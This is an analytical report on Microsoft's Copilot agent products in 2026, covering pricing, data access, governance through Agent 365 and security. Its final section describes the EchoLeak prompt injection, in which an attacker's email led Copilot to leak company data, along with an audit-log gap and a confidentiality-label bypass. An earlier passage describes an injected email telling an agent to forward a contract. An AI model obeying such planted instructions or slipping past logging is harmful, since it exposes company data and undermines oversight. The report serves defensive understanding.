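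According to the FAQ, Microsoft evaluates Scout on measures including task completion, response quality and user ratings. Task completion means, for example, that the agent created the requested file or sent the email. An email with the wrong delivery date could pass that test, so a company trying Autopilot should also count the corrections its employees make.

### Workspaces: the shared version

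An Autopilot belongs to one person, even if colleagues can talk to it. Copilot Workspaces are shared spaces for a team, its agents and Copilot, according to Constantin. Nadella calls them a "true multiplayer form factor". TechSpot's *Microsoft thinks it can make agentic AI work for the whole company* (2026) says that most of the excitement about agents has so far focused on individual use, and that Microsoft is now aiming at whole organisations.

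During a product launch, three colleagues who each ask Copilot for a list of open problems may get three different lists and have to compare them. In a shared space, they could work from one list. If an engineer corrected it, a marketing manager and her agent would see the correction too.

Office Watch pointed out that an ordinary Copilot licence was not enough to get Workspaces, although IANS's *Microsoft rolls out agentic AI tools, Copilot Workspaces at Ignite conference* (2026) could give the impression that everyone was getting them that week.

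A shared space also complicates the rule that Copilot uses only what the person asking may open. Suppose the launch team includes an outside contractor who can't open the pricing file. If the marketing manager, who can open it, asks Copilot for the expected profit and Copilot answers in a space they both read, the contractor can see information from that file.

One solution is for Copilot to use only material that every member may open, which would protect the pricing file but make the answers poorer whenever someone with fewer rights joined. It could also show the answer only to people with access to the sources, but then members would no longer all see the same thing. Or it could treat anything a member adds to the space as shared with the whole team, which is simple but means members must decide whether the whole team may see a file before adding it.

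Agents raise the same problem, since the marketing manager's Autopilot may retain something from her email that the contractor should not know. Before putting outsiders in a Workspace, a company should test this with a harmless file that only some members can open. It should also check whether a new member can read older answers.

### When the agent has to ask

Microsoft's clearest rules about asking permission come from the Scout preview. Before sending an email, posting in Teams or running certain commands, Scout paused and showed the user what it was about to do. The user could approve the action once, deny it or choose "Always allow", which allowed similar actions in future. Scout's background modes had stricter permissions than conversations did, because the user might not be watching.

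Microsoft also wrote that Scout did not carry out sensitive actions without "explicit consent". But a user could consent well in advance by choosing "Always allow", and might have forgotten that choice by the time Scout acted. Scout also had optional modes that skipped step-by-step approval, which Microsoft advised customers to use only for low-risk work. Microsoft ruled out using Scout for legal filings, medical decisions and financial transactions that bypass the usual approvals, unless a person reviewed the work.

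Administrators can decide whether Autopilot's actions go ahead automatically, which is probably the most important choice they make about it. If the agent asks for approval at every step, its user spends the day approving small steps and may stop reading them, but if it asks too rarely, a customer could be the first to notice a mistake. A sensible start would be to let it prepare drafts and update its own lists without approval, but require approval for anything that goes outside the company or commits money.

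### When instructions conflict

Microsoft explained in a second FAQ that users could send Scout new instructions while it was working, but that Scout queued them and processed them in order. In an emergency, the pause or cancel button was therefore safer than typing "stop".

Scout treated emails, web pages and Teams messages as information, not as instructions. If a stranger emailed an instruction to forward a contract, Scout was supposed to treat it as part of the email's contents. This defends against prompt injection, and it also settles many ordinary conflicts between the user and other people in the user's favour.

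Autopilot can't apply that rule in quite the same way, because it is meant to take work from colleagues through Teams. Suppose its owner wants suppliers confirmed by 1 March, and a colleague asks it to tell one of them that April is fine. The colleague may have good reasons, or may not know about the deadline. The safest response would be to draft the message and ask the owner before sending it. A team would do well to agree that colleagues can request information and drafts from someone's Autopilot, but only its owner can change its goals.

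### Who is responsible for the message

Because Sebastian has its own identity, a company can tell whether a message came from Sebastian or from the manager it works for. Quickenden writes that companies can monitor, govern and secure such an identity "just like a human worker", and calls this a huge cultural change. The comparison works better for security than for responsibility, because a manager can ask an employee to explain a bad decision and warn them not to repeat it, but can only reconfigure Sebastian.

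Microsoft advises Scout users to treat its messages and documents as drafts and review them before they go out. It seems fair to hold a person responsible for a message they have read and approved. Automatic approval spreads responsibility between the owner who set the goal and the administrator who removed the check, neither of whom saw the message.

In *Microsoft Wants to Run the Agentic Enterprise* (2026), the analyst Hinchcliffe tells chief information officers that they need to decide what they will delegate. For a persistent agent, that decision should include naming the person responsible for its work and someone to take over when that person is on holiday, because the agent will keep sending messages.

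People outside the company also need to know when they are dealing with an AI agent. A supplier who hears from "Sebastian" that a late delivery is acceptable may reasonably think an employee has agreed to it. Naming the account "Sebastian, Maria's AI agent" and requiring Maria to confirm any change to an order herself would each prevent some of the confusion.

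## Company data and outside software

To answer a customer's email properly, an agent needs to find out what the customer ordered and what the company has already promised. No AI model contains those facts, and competing companies can rent the same models. At Ignite, Spataro therefore singled out Work IQ as what "sets Copilot apart". Work IQ is the layer that finds the relevant parts of a company's Microsoft 365 data. Nadella had made a related argument to Stratechery in June, when he said that a company is protected from its competitors by its tacit knowledge, the things its employees know but may never have written down.

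This argument suits Microsoft, which gets many of Copilot's models from competitors but already stores its customers' mail and documents. It also has some merit. Nopanen (2026), in *Models Are Everywhere. Your Context Isn't*, imagines a management meeting where the sales director reports quarterly revenue of 14.2 million and finance has 13.6 million. A regional manager has a third number from an old spreadsheet, and the company's AI agent presents a fourth as fact. A better model would not help much, because it would still lack the finance department's definition of revenue.

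### 19.5 exabytes

According to Spataro, Microsoft 365 holds more than 19.5 exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Every week customers add 90 billion emails, 15 billion Teams messages and 10 billion files. If all of this belonged to the roughly 450 million commercial seats, each seat would average about 43 gigabytes of stored data and 200 new emails a week. The email figure may count some messages twice, since Microsoft's *What's new in Work IQ at Ignite 2026* (2026) describes it as emails "sent and received".

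The totals show how much office work passes through Microsoft's servers, but they are a poor guide to what any one customer gets, because Copilot at one company cannot use another company's mail. A firm of 40 people has only what its staff have written and received, including abandoned drafts and five versions of the same price list.

Microsoft also writes that Copilot with Work IQ can reason over 300,000 items a minute. It is unclear whether this figure is for one customer or the whole service. If it is for the whole service, it would equal about 3 billion items a week, a small part of the 115 billion that customers add. Either way, the figure measures speed, not whether Copilot picks the right information, such as the correct price list.

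### How Work IQ selects and checks

Microsoft's *Announcing the new Work IQ APIs* explains that Work IQ continuously processes email, calendars, meetings, chats, files and data from other business systems. It also records who works with whom and in what role. It uses this information to build a semantic index, which organises content by meaning, so a search for "late delivery" can find a message about a "delayed shipment". It adds knowledge specific to the business and a memory of the user's earlier work. Helm (2026) notes in *Work IQ Models Work for Microsoft 365 Copilot* that Copilot can therefore use a customer's own terms in its answers.

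If a manager asks what the company promised a customer called Harlow, a plain keyword search would return every message containing the name. Work IQ could also consider that the colleague who runs the Harlow account met the manager on Tuesday, and put the notes from that meeting near the top. Microsoft lists the factors used in this selection but doesn't explain how much weight each one gets, so customers have to judge it by the results.

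Since 2023, Copilot has searched only items the user has permission to open. At Ignite, Microsoft stressed that this check takes place outside the language model. Even if a cleverly worded request misleads the model, the model cannot reveal a file it never received. When an agent registered in Agent 365 makes the request, Work IQ checks the agent's own permissions on every call.

Work IQ can only enforce the permissions a company has set, even if they were set carelessly. If someone has mistakenly shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company, an employee who asks Copilot about pay may now find the spreadsheet in seconds.

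Developers can also use Work IQ in their own agents, through an application programming interface (API), which is a way for one program to request data or actions from another. With Microsoft's older APIs, an agent might ask separately for emails, calendar entries and files, receive the raw records and then work out how they fit together. Work IQ does much of this on Microsoft's side. Specialised language models pick out and arrange the relevant material, and strip out clutter such as message identification codes. The new API has four parts:

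- Chat returns the answer Copilot would give, with its sources.
- Context returns the material behind such an answer, so that the developer's own agent can write one.
- Tools carries out actions such as sending an email or scheduling a meeting, through ten general commands that replace hundreds of specific ones.
- Workspaces stores an agent's notes and half-finished work. It is separate from the Copilot Workspaces that teams share.

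At Ignite, Microsoft added a function called Listen, which lets an agent respond when a message or business event arrives instead of repeatedly checking for it. Agents can also read the transcript of a Teams meeting while people are still talking. With more than 60 new SharePoint operations, an agent asked for a tracker can build a working one, whereas before it might have written instructions for building it.

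### Speed, tokens and accuracy

Enterprise DNA, a site for people who build business AI, reports that Microsoft measured Work IQ as twice as fast as the traditional Microsoft 365 APIs and found that it used 80% fewer tokens to retrieve the same context. Tokens are the word fragments that models process and generate, and suppliers usually charge by the token. Spataro claims that Work IQ gives accurate answers that traditional APIs cannot match, but neither measurement tests accuracy. Microsoft's own IT department reports richer and more relevant results, which is encouraging but not independent evidence.

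An 80% saving in tokens would not cut the customer's bill by 80%. If an agent used to read 100,000 tokens for a task and now reads 20,000, the customer pays for 80,000 fewer tokens but also pays Microsoft for the processing Work IQ did to condense the material. Whether the customer saves money depends on both prices.

A company could test Work IQ itself with about 50 questions whose answers it already knows. It would put them to the same model twice, once with Work IQ and once with an ordinary search tool, and compare the mistakes and the total cost. Some of the questions should concern files the tester is not permitted to open. Nadella told Stratechery that private tests of this kind may be the most important intellectual property a company creates. That is a large claim, but without such a test a company has to take its supplier's word for the quality of the answers.

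### The four parts of Microsoft IQ

Much of a company's knowledge is outside its mail and documents. Microsoft launched Work IQ, Fabric IQ and Foundry IQ in November 2025 (Allen, 2025, *Microsoft Debuts Work IQ, Fabric IQ, and Foundry IQ*) and has since added Web IQ. Microsoft IQ combines the four. *Introducing the new Microsoft IQ* (Kesselman, 2026) presents it as a platform for managing the context that a company's agents need.

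In the happier version of Nopanen's meeting, the agent knows all of the facts in the right-hand column.

| Part | What it supplies | Likely contribution to the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Work IQ | People, messages, meetings and files in Microsoft 365 | Who has been working on the stalled deals |
| Fabric IQ | Business figures and their agreed definitions | The revenue figure that finance uses |
| Foundry IQ | A shared way to search the company's knowledge sources | The contract terms of the two largest deals |
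| Web IQ | Current information from the web | A competitor's price cut the day before |

Fabric IQ can give everyone the same definition of revenue, but only after people at the company have agreed on one. For example, the sales team may count an order when the customer signs, while finance counts it when the invoice goes out.

Microsoft IQ became generally available at Ignite without a new contract or price tier, according to 日本時事新聞's *マイクロソフト、AIエージェント基盤「Microsoft IQ」を一般提供 Ignite 2026* (2026), a Japanese news report. Microsoft also lowered the price of Web IQ and opened it to all customers of its Azure cloud.

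More than 350 connectors link to other suppliers' software, but a company with a dozen important systems needs to know whether those twelve are covered and what each connector allows. One may let an agent read and change every record, while another may only let it search.

### Plugins and skills for four departments

A connector gives Copilot access to data, and a skill gives it instructions for a task. A plugin is an add-on that can package connectors and skills for a particular program or job. At Ignite, Spataro announced new plugins and skills for sales, service, finance and legal teams. Millward describes them as role-based extensions, so a lawyer and a salesperson at the same company would see different ones.

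A sales plugin, for instance, might connect to customer records and include a skill that lists what to check before a renewal call, so employees would not have to write those instructions themselves. But ready-made skills suit ordinary procedures best. A legal team with unusual contract rules would have to adapt them and test the result.

Microsoft also has its own business applications to connect, called Dynamics 365. They include an ERP system and a customer relationship management (CRM) system for tracking customers, deals and contracts. In October, *Bringing CRM into the flow of work and agents into business process* (Teper, 2026) introduced skills and agents that let sales and service staff look up customers and act on their records from Teams. Constantin reported that Nadella announced further Dynamics 365 plugins in the keynote.

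Microsoft has also brought Dynamics 365 data into Work IQ, so an agent can consider a deal together with the emails and meetings about it. Work IQ follows the permissions and business rules a customer has already set in Dynamics. The ERP connection was still in preview at Ignite.

### Copilotforce and Salesforce in Copilot

Salesforce sells a CRM system that competes with Microsoft's Dynamics 365. At Ignite, the two companies announced a collaboration called Copilotforce (Moore, 2026, *Salesforce and Microsoft team up for 'Copilotforce'*). The plugin that employees use is called Salesforce in Copilot, so an administrator who wants to try it would look for that name.

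overfeed.news' *Microsoft and Salesforce Launch Copilotforce, Tie Customer Data into Microsoft AI* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's announcement, gives the state of each part. OneLake and Data 360 are the companies' respective stores for business data.

| Part of Copilotforce | State on 17 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Salesforce in Copilot | Public preview |
| Sales Cloud in Teams | Pilot, with an open beta due later in 2026 |
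| Use of OneLake data in Salesforce Data 360 | General availability |
| Sharing of Data 360 data with OneLake | Public preview |

Salesforce in Copilot has more than 38 ready-made sales skills. In Taiwan, 葉 (2026) reported in *微軟結盟Salesforce推Copilotforce 整合雙方AI與CRM資料* that salespeople can use it to review their pipeline, summarize calls and carry out tasks in Salesforce without leaving Microsoft's programs. The data connections don't require copying whole databases between the two companies' systems.

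Salesforce's permissions still control who can see customer records, and its business rules still apply, while Microsoft's compliance rules cover the messages and documents. The user has to confirm any change to the CRM before Copilot makes it. This is a sensible way to prevent errors such as a wrong price or a deal marked as won too early, but it would also delay an agent working overnight, when nobody is there to confirm.

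The consulting firm Accenture is the pilot customer and also a partner that will install the product for others, so its enthusiasm is not independent. Accenture has given Copilot to more than 740,000 people and has 55,000 Salesforce users, about one for every 13 people with Copilot. The plugin would therefore be useful mainly to a minority of staff, even at one of Salesforce's largest customers.

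### What a competitor gains inside Copilot

Nadella told Stratechery that business software companies used to build the data, the business rules and the screens as one product and charge for them together. A plugin separates the screens from the rest. When a salesperson updates a deal in Copilot, the update still uses Salesforce's records and rules, but the salesperson is looking at Microsoft's product.

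Salesforce has accepted this. In August, Salesforce (2026) announced Claudeforce, a partnership with Anthropic that includes 37 sales skills inside Claude. It argued that software had become "a system that powers every interface". On 2 December, Salesforce (2026) added ChatGPTforce, a similar partnership with OpenAI, which lets people update records by voice in ChatGPT and gives OpenAI's always-on agents live data from Salesforce.

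For now Salesforce probably gains. Employees who avoided its screens may use its data more often, and it does not depend on Microsoft's goodwill because there are three assistants to choose from. The danger will come when a customer renews its contract. A finance director may ask why the company pays Salesforce's prices for a system that few people open, and Microsoft has Dynamics 365 to offer. Moving years of customer records and rules would still be a lot of work, which gives Salesforce some protection, and more than a small supplier with one simple product has.

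Microsoft gains a useful feature, but its main AI competitors have it too, so it gives customers little reason to stay with Copilot.

### Outside agents and what they cost

Microsoft has also opened Work IQ to its competitors. Agents built elsewhere can reach it through common protocols, including MCP, a standard way of connecting AI models to tools and data. ChatGPT customers with a Business or Enterprise plan can now get a Work IQ plugin from ChatGPT's directory. ChatGPT can then use their Outlook emails, Teams conversations and SharePoint files to prepare for a meeting or draft a proposal.

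This makes Spataro's claim harder to accept as he put it. If an employee can get answers based on Work IQ in ChatGPT, Work IQ is an advantage of Microsoft 365 more than of the Copilot app. Nadella seemed comfortable with that in June. He described Work IQ as the little-known database underneath Microsoft 365 and was pleased that agents could now use it "from any place". Microsoft can earn money from the database even when people use it through another company's chat app.

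In January, Helm wrote that most uses of Work IQ would require a Copilot licence. Under the API terms that Microsoft (2026) published in June, customers pay by use, in a unit called Copilot Credits, and need no separate per-user licence for the API. They pay whether they build their own agent on Work IQ or use another supplier's agent that gets Microsoft 365 data through the API. Each action through Tools costs 0.1 credits, so an agent that performed one every minute would use 144 credits in 24 hours. The price of Chat and Context requests is harder to predict because it varies with their difficulty.

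A company could therefore pay OpenAI for ChatGPT and then pay Microsoft to let ChatGPT use the company's own emails. Microsoft provides a service for the money, and Nadella said Cowork's use of Work IQ would also be billed by usage. A fair comparison would need the full price of the same task in both products.

Using an outside agent also affects where the data goes. Microsoft promised in June that data and insights in Work IQ would stay within the customer's Microsoft 365 environment. Once Work IQ passes part of a contract to ChatGPT, OpenAI's terms also matter.

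### How hard it would be to leave

Microsoft's *Achieving success with AI* (2026) states that Copilot offers several models "without locking customers into a single provider". This is true of the models, since customers can switch from GPT to Claude in a menu in a moment, but moving ten years of mail, files and permissions out of Microsoft 365 can take a large company many months.

Some of the material is easy to move. Documents made in Copilot are ordinary Office files that other programs can open, and a company can copy its mail to another service. Skills may also transfer if they are mostly written instructions. The company would have to rebuild the connections to other software and the permissions for each agent. The hardest part to replace would be what Work IQ has inferred from the data, such as which colleagues matter to which project and what each user prefers. A new supplier could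 index the same documents, but its assistant might have less information about the company for some time.

Hinchcliffe sees Microsoft IQ as an attempt to collect what a company knows about its own work so that agents can use it and add to it. Hinchcliffe thinks chief information officers must decide who controls that collected knowledge. The best time to decide is before signing a contract. A customer could ask Microsoft which memories, definitions and skills can be exported, and in what format, and then test the export with one department. It could also keep important definitions and procedures in its own documents, which would help new employees too.

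### The British competition case

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been investigating Microsoft's business software, including Copilot, Windows, Word, Excel and Teams, since May 2026. In *Microsoft's business software ecosystem*, the CMA asked whether bundling, default settings and limits on how well other products work with Microsoft's make it harder for customers to switch. In June, *The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026) covered responses concerning customers as small as a parish council and a public-sector bill of £60 million.

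On 16 October the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the regulator set rules for how the company behaves in the business software market. More than a million British businesses and public bodies use the products concerned, according to *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026). *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the regulator cited barriers to switching and was looking into bundling and the position of Copilot's rivals. Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* adds that the CMA might make it easier for outside developers to connect their products to Microsoft's.

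Microsoft usually defends bundling as convenient. Nadella told Stratechery that a customer with an agent immediately needs security, monitoring and a safe place to run it, and would otherwise have to find five separate products. Many IT departments would agree, but a competitor with a better assistant may struggle to sell it to a company that already has Microsoft's in its package. Bank of America's Liani had counted that bundling among Copilot's strengths.

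The operating-system claim is awkward for Microsoft because a regulator has more reason to worry about a product that its maker describes as the foundation for all work. Nadella repeated the claim four days after the CMA's consultation closed. Microsoft can cite Salesforce in Copilot and the Work IQ plugin in ChatGPT as evidence that it lets competitors in, but the CMA will probably care more about the terms and prices of that access than about whether it exists.

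The CMA published the responses to its proposal on 2 December. Its *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a decision. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) lists AI features among the subjects the regulator may work on further, so any rules about Copilot would come later still.

The CMA has a separate case about how Microsoft sold Copilot to subscribers. In *CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Pricing Disclosure*, Corbeels (2026) reported in July that the CMA was investigating whether Microsoft misled subscribers in January 2025, when it added Copilot to Microsoft 365 plans and raised their prices. Because the case is about what Microsoft told customers, Microsoft could lose it without having to separate Copilot from Office.

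## Managing agents, their cost and their risks

Microsoft launched Agent 365, a tool for supervising agents, in May 2026. It gives a company's IT staff, security staff and managers a shared view of the company's agents and, increasingly, of their cost.

### From registration to shut-off

A wholesaler's sales team might build an agent in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent-building tool, to chase unpaid invoices. The agent runs on Salesforce's servers, so the IT department may not know it exists. Microsoft (2026) explains that an administrator connects Agentforce to Agent 365 once. Agent 365 then copies the agents it finds there into its registry, alongside those from Microsoft's own tools, without anyone having to change the agents' code. Each entry lists where the agent came from, who owns it and which tools it uses.

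Next, the agent receives its own identity in Entra, called an Entra Agent ID. At Ignite, Microsoft was still extending these IDs to 11 outside platforms, including those of Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and expected to finish in December.

Once the agent has an ID, the IT department can set conditions on its access, such as blocking a sign-in that looks risky. Salesforce's own permissions still control which customer records the agent can open, so the wholesaler has to keep two sets of rules consistent.

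On supported platforms, Agent 365 also records what someone asked the agent to do, what the agent did, which models and tools it called and whether it succeeded. If a customer complains about a reminder for an invoice it has already paid, the IT department can look up what happened. The level of detail varies by platform, so an administrator should check what the log contains before relying on it.

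The IT department stops the agent by revoking its access. This blocks it from systems that check its Entra ID, but the department would also have to block it in any system that accepts a separate password. Revoking access doesn't recall reminders the agent has already sent.

Agents on employees' own computers are harder to find, because an employee can install one without asking. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which summarises a report by Dark Reading, says administrators can now detect 60 types of agent on Windows devices, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and restrict those the company has not approved. Microsoft says security teams can restrict a risky agent without removing the employee's own access, which makes it easier to act on a suspicion.

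### What counts towards 50 million

Constantin reported that Agent 365 "already manages 50 million agents". Microsoft says only that organisations have registered more than 50 million since May. It does not define "agent" when giving the figure, and the total may include idle agents and forgotten experiments.

The total also depends on how companies set up their agents. A bank that builds one agent for 3,000 branch employees would presumably register one. If each employee had an Autopilot with its own identity, the bank would register 3,000, even if together they did less work than the single agent. Agents copied in from Salesforce or Amazon may count too, so the total doesn't measure how many agents run on Microsoft's technology.

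Fifty million registered agents is about one for every nine of Microsoft 365's roughly 450 million commercial seats. That is a lot for six months, and it supports Microsoft's argument that companies need a list of their agents. The number of agents that completed a task in the past month would better measure how much companies use them.

### Seats and credits

Until 2026 a company could calculate its Copilot bill by multiplying the number of licences by the price per licence. Now it also pays for some of the work Copilot does. The prices here are US list prices, and large customers often negotiate their own.

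| Item | List price | When Microsoft set it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | $30 per user per month | Launch, November 2023 |
| Copilot Business, for organisations with fewer than 300 seats | $21 per user per month | Launch, December 2025 |
| Agent 365 | $15 per user per month | Launch, May 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 E7, which combines the top Office subscription with Copilot and Agent 365 | $99 per user per month | Launch, May 2026 |
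| Copilot Credits, pay-as-you-go | $0.01 per credit | In force November 2025 |
| Copilot Credits, prepaid pack | $200 a month for 25,000 credits | In force November 2025 |

The credit prices come from Ultima (2025), a reseller, which also describes a discount of 5% to 20% for buying 300,000 or more credits in advance and using them at any time over the next year. The monthly pack is already 20% cheaper than pay-as-you-go, so buying a year ahead mainly helps a company whose use is uneven, such as an accounting firm with a busy spring.

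A Copilot licence covers Copilot inside the Office programs and chat that draws on the user's work data. Copilot Business customers also need a Microsoft 365 plan. The reseller ManageProtect lists bundles that combine Copilot Business with the Basic, Standard or Premium plan.

Customers pay for most of the longer work with credits. In its July guide to credits, Microsoft (2026) argues that a fixed price suits tasks with many steps badly because the computing they need varies so much. This is reasonable, since one employee may ask Cowork to tidy a list while another has it compare 4,000 files. Charging by credits also moves the risk of an expensive month from Microsoft to the customer.

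Millward reported in September that Home, Code and Autopilot are all billed by usage. For Home, this probably refers to Cowork, because ordinary chat comes with the licence. Managed Runtime, which hosts the applications people build, also uses credits, as does Work IQ when other software calls it.

Copilot Studio's prices are clearer. Collab365's *Microsoft starts metering Copilot agents and Cowork with pay-as-you-go credits* lists them as 1 credit for a scripted answer, 2 for an AI-written one and 5 for an action. An agent that takes 30 actions to process an order would therefore use 150 credits, or $1.50. People with a full Copilot licence often pay nothing extra for the core functions, so the same agent can cost extra for some employees but not others.

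### The default that changed on 2 November

In June, Collab365's *Microsoft adds pay-as-you-go billing for some Copilot features* reported that the new billing option was off until an administrator enabled it. Customers who left it off could not incur charges through it, but they could lose a feature. That month Microsoft also moved Cowork in the Frontier program to usage-based billing. It warned administrators that users would lose access after a grace period unless their company set up billing, but that their old chats would still be there if it did so later.

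Microsoft reversed the default for Copilot Business, the licence for smaller firms. Millward reported that from 2 November 2026, usage-based billing is on for eligible services under these licences unless the customer changes the setting.

Microsoft can argue that this lets employees start using Cowork without waiting for someone to find a billing page. But small firms are the least likely to have someone who reads every licence notice. A large company has a purchasing department to question an unexpected charge, while the owner of a 20-person firm may first see it on the credit card statement.

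Administrators can set spending limits and see who is using credits, and employees can see their own usage and what they have left. Companies can also divide prepaid credits between departments for use in Copilot Chat. If pay-as-you-go is off, Copilot Chat use cannot exceed the prepaid amount. This is the safest arrangement for a firm with a fixed budget, and since November Copilot Business customers have had to make sure it is in place.

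Small firms also have to work out which new features they have paid for. Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026) sorted the conference's announcements into those that work with existing plans and those that need Copilot, Agent 365 or E7.

### A firm of 100 people

The prices in this example are real, but the firm and its usage are invented. The firm has 100 employees, all with Copilot Business. Eighty are light users who mostly chat and occasionally give Cowork a small job, using 200 credits a month each. The other 20 run agents every day and use 5,000 credits a month each.

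| Item | Calculation | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | 100 × $21 | $2,100 |
| Light users' credits | 80 × 200 × $0.01 | $160 |
| Heavy users' credits | 20 × 5,000 × $0.01 | $1,000 |
| Total | | $3,260 |

Four prepaid packs would cover the heavy users' 100,000 credits for $800, bringing the total down to $3,060. A fifth pack for the light users would cost $200, more than the $160 they spend on pay-as-you-go, so the firm should stop at four. Agent 365 for everyone would add $1,500 a month, which is hard to justify if the firm has only a few agents.

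The bill could rise quickly. If the 20 heavy users used up their monthly credits in a week, as some of Chris Regan's customers did, and the firm kept raising their quota, each would use about 21,400 credits a month. Together, their credits would cost nearly $4,300 a month, and the firm's total would roughly double to $6,500, even if the other 80 people used no more than before.

The light users' licences cost $1,680 a month, more than the heavy users' credits in the original budget. If 30 of the light users hardly open Copilot, dropping their licences would save $630 a month. A finance manager who looks only at the usage charges could miss this saving, because unused licences don't add to those charges.

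### What Business Analytics can show

Microsoft wants companies to do this kind of calculation inside Agent 365. Business Analytics, which it announced at Ignite, shows how much AI a company and its teams use, forecasts spending and recommends changes. Nadella called it "an ERP system of AI usage", which suggests that AI work has become another resource to account for, like money or inventory. At the time of the announcement, only customers in the Frontier program could try Business Analytics.

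Microsoft has good reason to offer such a tool. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents* (Duprey, 2026) cites the research firm Gartner's warning that companies will scrap many AI projects because their value is unclear. Duprey describes Nadella's plan as a ledger that could determine who is blamed or who pays.

The costs in such a ledger should be fairly reliable, because Microsoft issues the credits and can count them. A manager could see that customer service spent $4,000 in October, that one agent accounted for most of it, and that at this rate the department will exceed its budget in December.

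Value is much harder to measure. According to Constantin, Business Analytics ties spending to outcomes. Suppose customer service closed 1,000 more requests in October than in September. The agent may have helped, but the department may also have hired two people, or customers may have asked easier questions. A chart that puts spending next to results can't separate these effects. The company would also need to compare similar teams with and without the agent, and count the requests that customers reopened because the first answer was wrong.

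Microsoft supplies this measuring tool and also earns more when customers use more AI. Its recommendations may still be good, and customers who see waste will sometimes cut back. But a company should choose its own measures of success before it opens the dashboard, or it may judge the agents by whatever Microsoft finds easiest to count.

### Perception: agents that attack, detect and fix

Attackers also use AI agents. Microsoft (2026) compares two phishing campaigns, in which criminals trick people into giving them access to their accounts. The recent one took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000, while a similar one a year earlier took about 14 days. The number of flaws to repair has risen too. According to ThreatRoundup, Microsoft counted more than 1,000 fixes in its November security update, compared with fewer than 100 in March.

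Microsoft's answer is Perception, a system of security agents that it introduced in July and made generally available at Ignite. The agents fall into three groups, named with terms security teams already use for their own staff. Red agents look for and test ways to break into a company's systems. Blue agents sort through alerts, investigate attacks and write rules to detect future ones. Green agents identify the most serious weaknesses and coordinate repairs.

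A playbook sets the order in which the agents work. After an alert about a strange sign-in, for example, one blue agent can judge whether the threat is real and explain why. A second can trace what the intruder did across email, accounts and devices, and recommend isolating a laptop. Daws (2026) notes in *Microsoft Perception coordinates security response agents* that people still have to approve high-impact actions.

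That approval protects the company from an agent that wrongly locks out the whole sales department. It also takes time, and an 85-minute attack can be over before the person on call has read the evidence. A security team could reduce the delay by deciding in advance which steps are easy to reverse, such as signing one user out, and letting the agents take those without approval.

Microsoft states that the Triage Agent can now handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue. This figure measures coverage, and a security team would also want to know the agent's accuracy. If a company gets 1,000 alerts a day, the agent would judge about 800 of them, and a 1% error rate would mean about eight wrong verdicts a day. Microsoft chose to quote modest praise from a customer, the German testing and certification company TÜV SÜD, which said the agent gave its analysts a helpful foundation for faster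 decisions.

*Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) lists four blue agents and the Recon Agent as generally available. Integrations and a feature for shielding vulnerable software were still in preview.

### "By definition, you can't"

Nadella asked the Ignite audience how anyone could trust technology this powerful, and answered that "by definition, you can't". Taken literally, this is too strong. People trust powerful things like aircraft and medicines, usually because someone has tested them and someone else checks the tests. The claim makes more sense as a rule that managers should ask for evidence of what an agent did rather than rely on its supplier's reputation.

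Microsoft makes a different argument in its post about Agent 365, that companies cannot trust what they cannot see. This implies that they can trust an agent once they see what it does, but an agent can still make bad decisions when all its actions are recorded, and somebody has to read the record in time to act.

The AI Transparency Initiative, which Microsoft launched the same day with more than 40 organisations, is an attempt to make such evidence more dependable. In its press release, Microsoft (2026) says that companies can observe much of what happens around an AI model but often cannot reconstruct what happened between a request and its result. AiSeek's *Microsoft launches AI transparency effort with more than 40 organizations* (2026) summarises the plan, which has three principles:

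- See: a company should have a record of the instruction an agent received, the permissions it had, the model it ran on, the data and tools it used and the actions it took.
- Verify: the evidence should show whether it comes from the model, the software running the model or an independent system, so that someone can compare them.
- Control: the company should govern access to its data, and the record should state the purpose and owner of the work.

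Verification is the most valuable of these. If an agent reports that it checked a contract before answering a customer, that report is only more text from a language model. A log kept by the contract database would show whether the agent opened the file, but not whether it understood the contract.

The participants, who include Accenture, Adobe, KPMG, Mastercard and Volvo Cars, plan to develop open standards that work across suppliers. A company that moved from one model to another could then keep its old records and continue auditing its agents in the same way. Microsoft intends to build the results into Copilot and Foundry, but no standard was finished at the launch.

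Microsoft will also play a larger role in work on agent standards at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and contribute its research. NIST writes technical standards and guidance that are mostly voluntary for companies. Competitors could trust a common method more if NIST is involved than if it came from Microsoft alone. NIST's involvement does not mean that it has approved Microsoft's plan or products.

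Many of the participants buy or install Microsoft's software, and they know what records an auditor asks for. A standard that works across suppliers also needs competing model developers to agree to produce the same evidence, and that agreement will be harder to get.

### Failures in Copilot itself

Several problems in 2025 and 2026 affected the protections Microsoft now asks customers to rely on. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a prompt injection attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. If Copilot used an attacker's email to answer an employee's question, it could pass company data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

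That August, Zack Korman, of the security training company Pistachio, reported a gap in Copilot's audit log. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a file and not link to it, the log might not show that Copilot had opened the file. Microsoft fixed this too, but Korman objected that the company did not plan to tell customers. They may therefore have older logs with gaps they don't know about, which matters if they ever have to prove who saw a document.

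Early in 2026 Copilot Chat summarised emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders that carried a confidential label, even where a company's rules should have kept them out. Microsoft blamed an error in its code and began to roll out a fix in February. It said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already allowed to see. This limits the harm, but companies had set their rules on the understanding that the label would keep the emails away from Copilot altogether.

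Microsoft repaired each of these faults, and outside researchers found two of them before any known harm. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection itself may never be eliminated, because a language model does not firmly separate the instructions it should follow from the text it is reading. The centre advised organisations to limit what a misled system could do.

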